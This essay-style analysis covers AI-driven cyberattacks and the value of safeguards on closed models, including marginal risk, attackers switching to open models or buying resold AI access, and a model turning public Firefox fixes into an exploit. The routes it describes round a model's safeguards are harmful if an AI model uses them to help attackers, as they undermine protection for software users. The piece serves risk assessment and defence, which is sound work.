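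It's hard to tell whether the gap in cybersecurity is closing. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. But its comparison didn't test whether open models could match the big jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Those jumps may be why Barry found a slightly longer lag in October, even though GLM-5.3 is newer.

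### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the result in a November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated hacking tools, originally made to test defences, with cheap open models or access to AI services from illegal resellers.

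An attacker who gives up on a guarded model and uses an open one is substituting one model for another. Buying resold access may be a bypass, since it can get the attacker to a closed model whose developer would have refused them an account. Better safeguards on closed models could help against resellers but would not prevent attackers from using open models.

The NCSC also said the tools gave attackers no new capability and exploited familiar weaknesses. The tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people do, and they are cheap to run. They are noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but the timing is only weak evidence that this model caused it, since better attack software could have had the same effect.

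### Putting attack steps into a risk estimate

Attackers can already do many of these things without AI, so the effect of a safeguard depends on how much AI adds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculated expected yearly losses as:

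attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues calculated the chance of success with a separate conjunctive model. They took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They included a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, then multiplied the probabilities of succeeding at each one. When an attacker could use several methods for a step, only one had to work.

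The starting figures describe attacks without useful help from AI and come from past incidents, industry data and expert review. To account for AI, experts looked at hacking tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated each of the four factors in the formula for attackers whose AI could solve a given task. A simulation then drew repeatedly from their estimates to produce a range of losses. AI can raise all four factors at once, and the increases multiply.

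The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could solve every task in both sets would raise it significantly further. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help either amateurs or experts more.

The evidence for these results is limited. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts for the other eight scenarios. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than they did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

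They also acknowledge that treating each step as a success or failure ignores partial success. A thief who copies half of a company's files may still have enough for blackmail. The model also doesn't capture tactics that improve an attacker's chances without being strictly necessary. Finally, the experts gave one probability for all uses of a tactic in an attack, although an intruder who has found one way to move between machines can often use it again.

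The most important assumption for judging safeguards is that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open model. The estimates therefore describe misuse with no effective safeguards. To measure the effect of safeguards on one model, an analyst would have to calculate the risk twice, once with that model's scores and once with those of the best substitute.

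### The marginal-risk argument

The difference between those two results is the model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds when other models already exist. Jones and colleagues cite Bommasani et al. and Kapoor et al., who argue that developers should assess marginal risk instead of a model's absolute risk.

Suppose an attack succeeds 4% of the time without AI, 10% with the best open model and 12% with a new closed model that has no safeguards. The new model adds eight percentage points over no AI, but only two over what attackers already have. Perfect safeguards on it would reduce the chance of success from 12% to 10%, preventing one in six of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

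OpenAI included a form of this argument in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The April 2025 version allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that lower requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

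In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applied similar reasoning to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking ability. Uren thought that by June open models had come close enough to it to make the dispute over the restriction pointless.

Safeguards on one AI model don't remove the danger if attackers can get an equivalent model. But delaying their access by a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, in late August. In between, trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

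Finding a software flaw protects users only once they have the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A head start is therefore worth less to defenders who publish fixes long before users receive them.

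Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay prevented a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert returns to an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. On this view, attacks would have increased, but mostly because what was coming anyway would have come sooner. One reason is that an attacker needs several things to go right to cause harm. Someone with the Firefox attack, for instance, still has to get people to visit a malicious page. Lambert's main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out.

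That evidence can't settle the question, because defenders had by then had access to Mythos Preview for nearly five months, a head start that an April release would not have given them. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

The best model may matter more than its lead in months suggests. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, but a small advantage at each step adds up over a long attack. In one of AISI's 32-step simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, although the two had performed about equally on short tasks. A capable model can also add risk without producing anything harmful, as Claude did in combination with Llama, so a developer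 who compares single models may underestimate its marginal risk.

Every developer can also use the same excuse. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, none with safeguards. Each can correctly say that adding safeguards to its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other two. Yet if all three added them, attackers would have to use something weaker. The blocking set contains all three models, so there is no benefit until the last company acts. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it would lower its own standards, but only slightly if that developer has almost no safeguards.

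The baseline also rises with each release. If ten successive models each raise the existing risk by 10%, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total risk becomes 2.6 times as high.

### When safeguards on one model are worth having

A safeguard on the most capable model gives defenders time, usually three to seven months by the 2026 estimates. That time is valuable when they can use it to make lasting repairs, such as fixing software flaws, but less valuable against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

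Once an equivalent open model exists, the safeguard can at most make attacks harder or more expensive, and it may not do even that. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the two models got about equally far. An attacker who knows how to run an open model may save money by switching. Under the model of how attackers choose, people who know only the popular chat services are more likely to give up because it is harder for them to learn a new method.

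A safeguard on one model removes the condition only if nobody can bypass it and no other available model or combination of models can supply what the attack needs. Even then, another company could undo this in a day by publishing its own model's weights, and nobody could recall the copies. Filtering dangerous material out of an open model's training data helps, but retraining can restore much of what the filter removed. Delivering browser fixes to users faster would protect them from the Firefox attack whichever model the attacker used.
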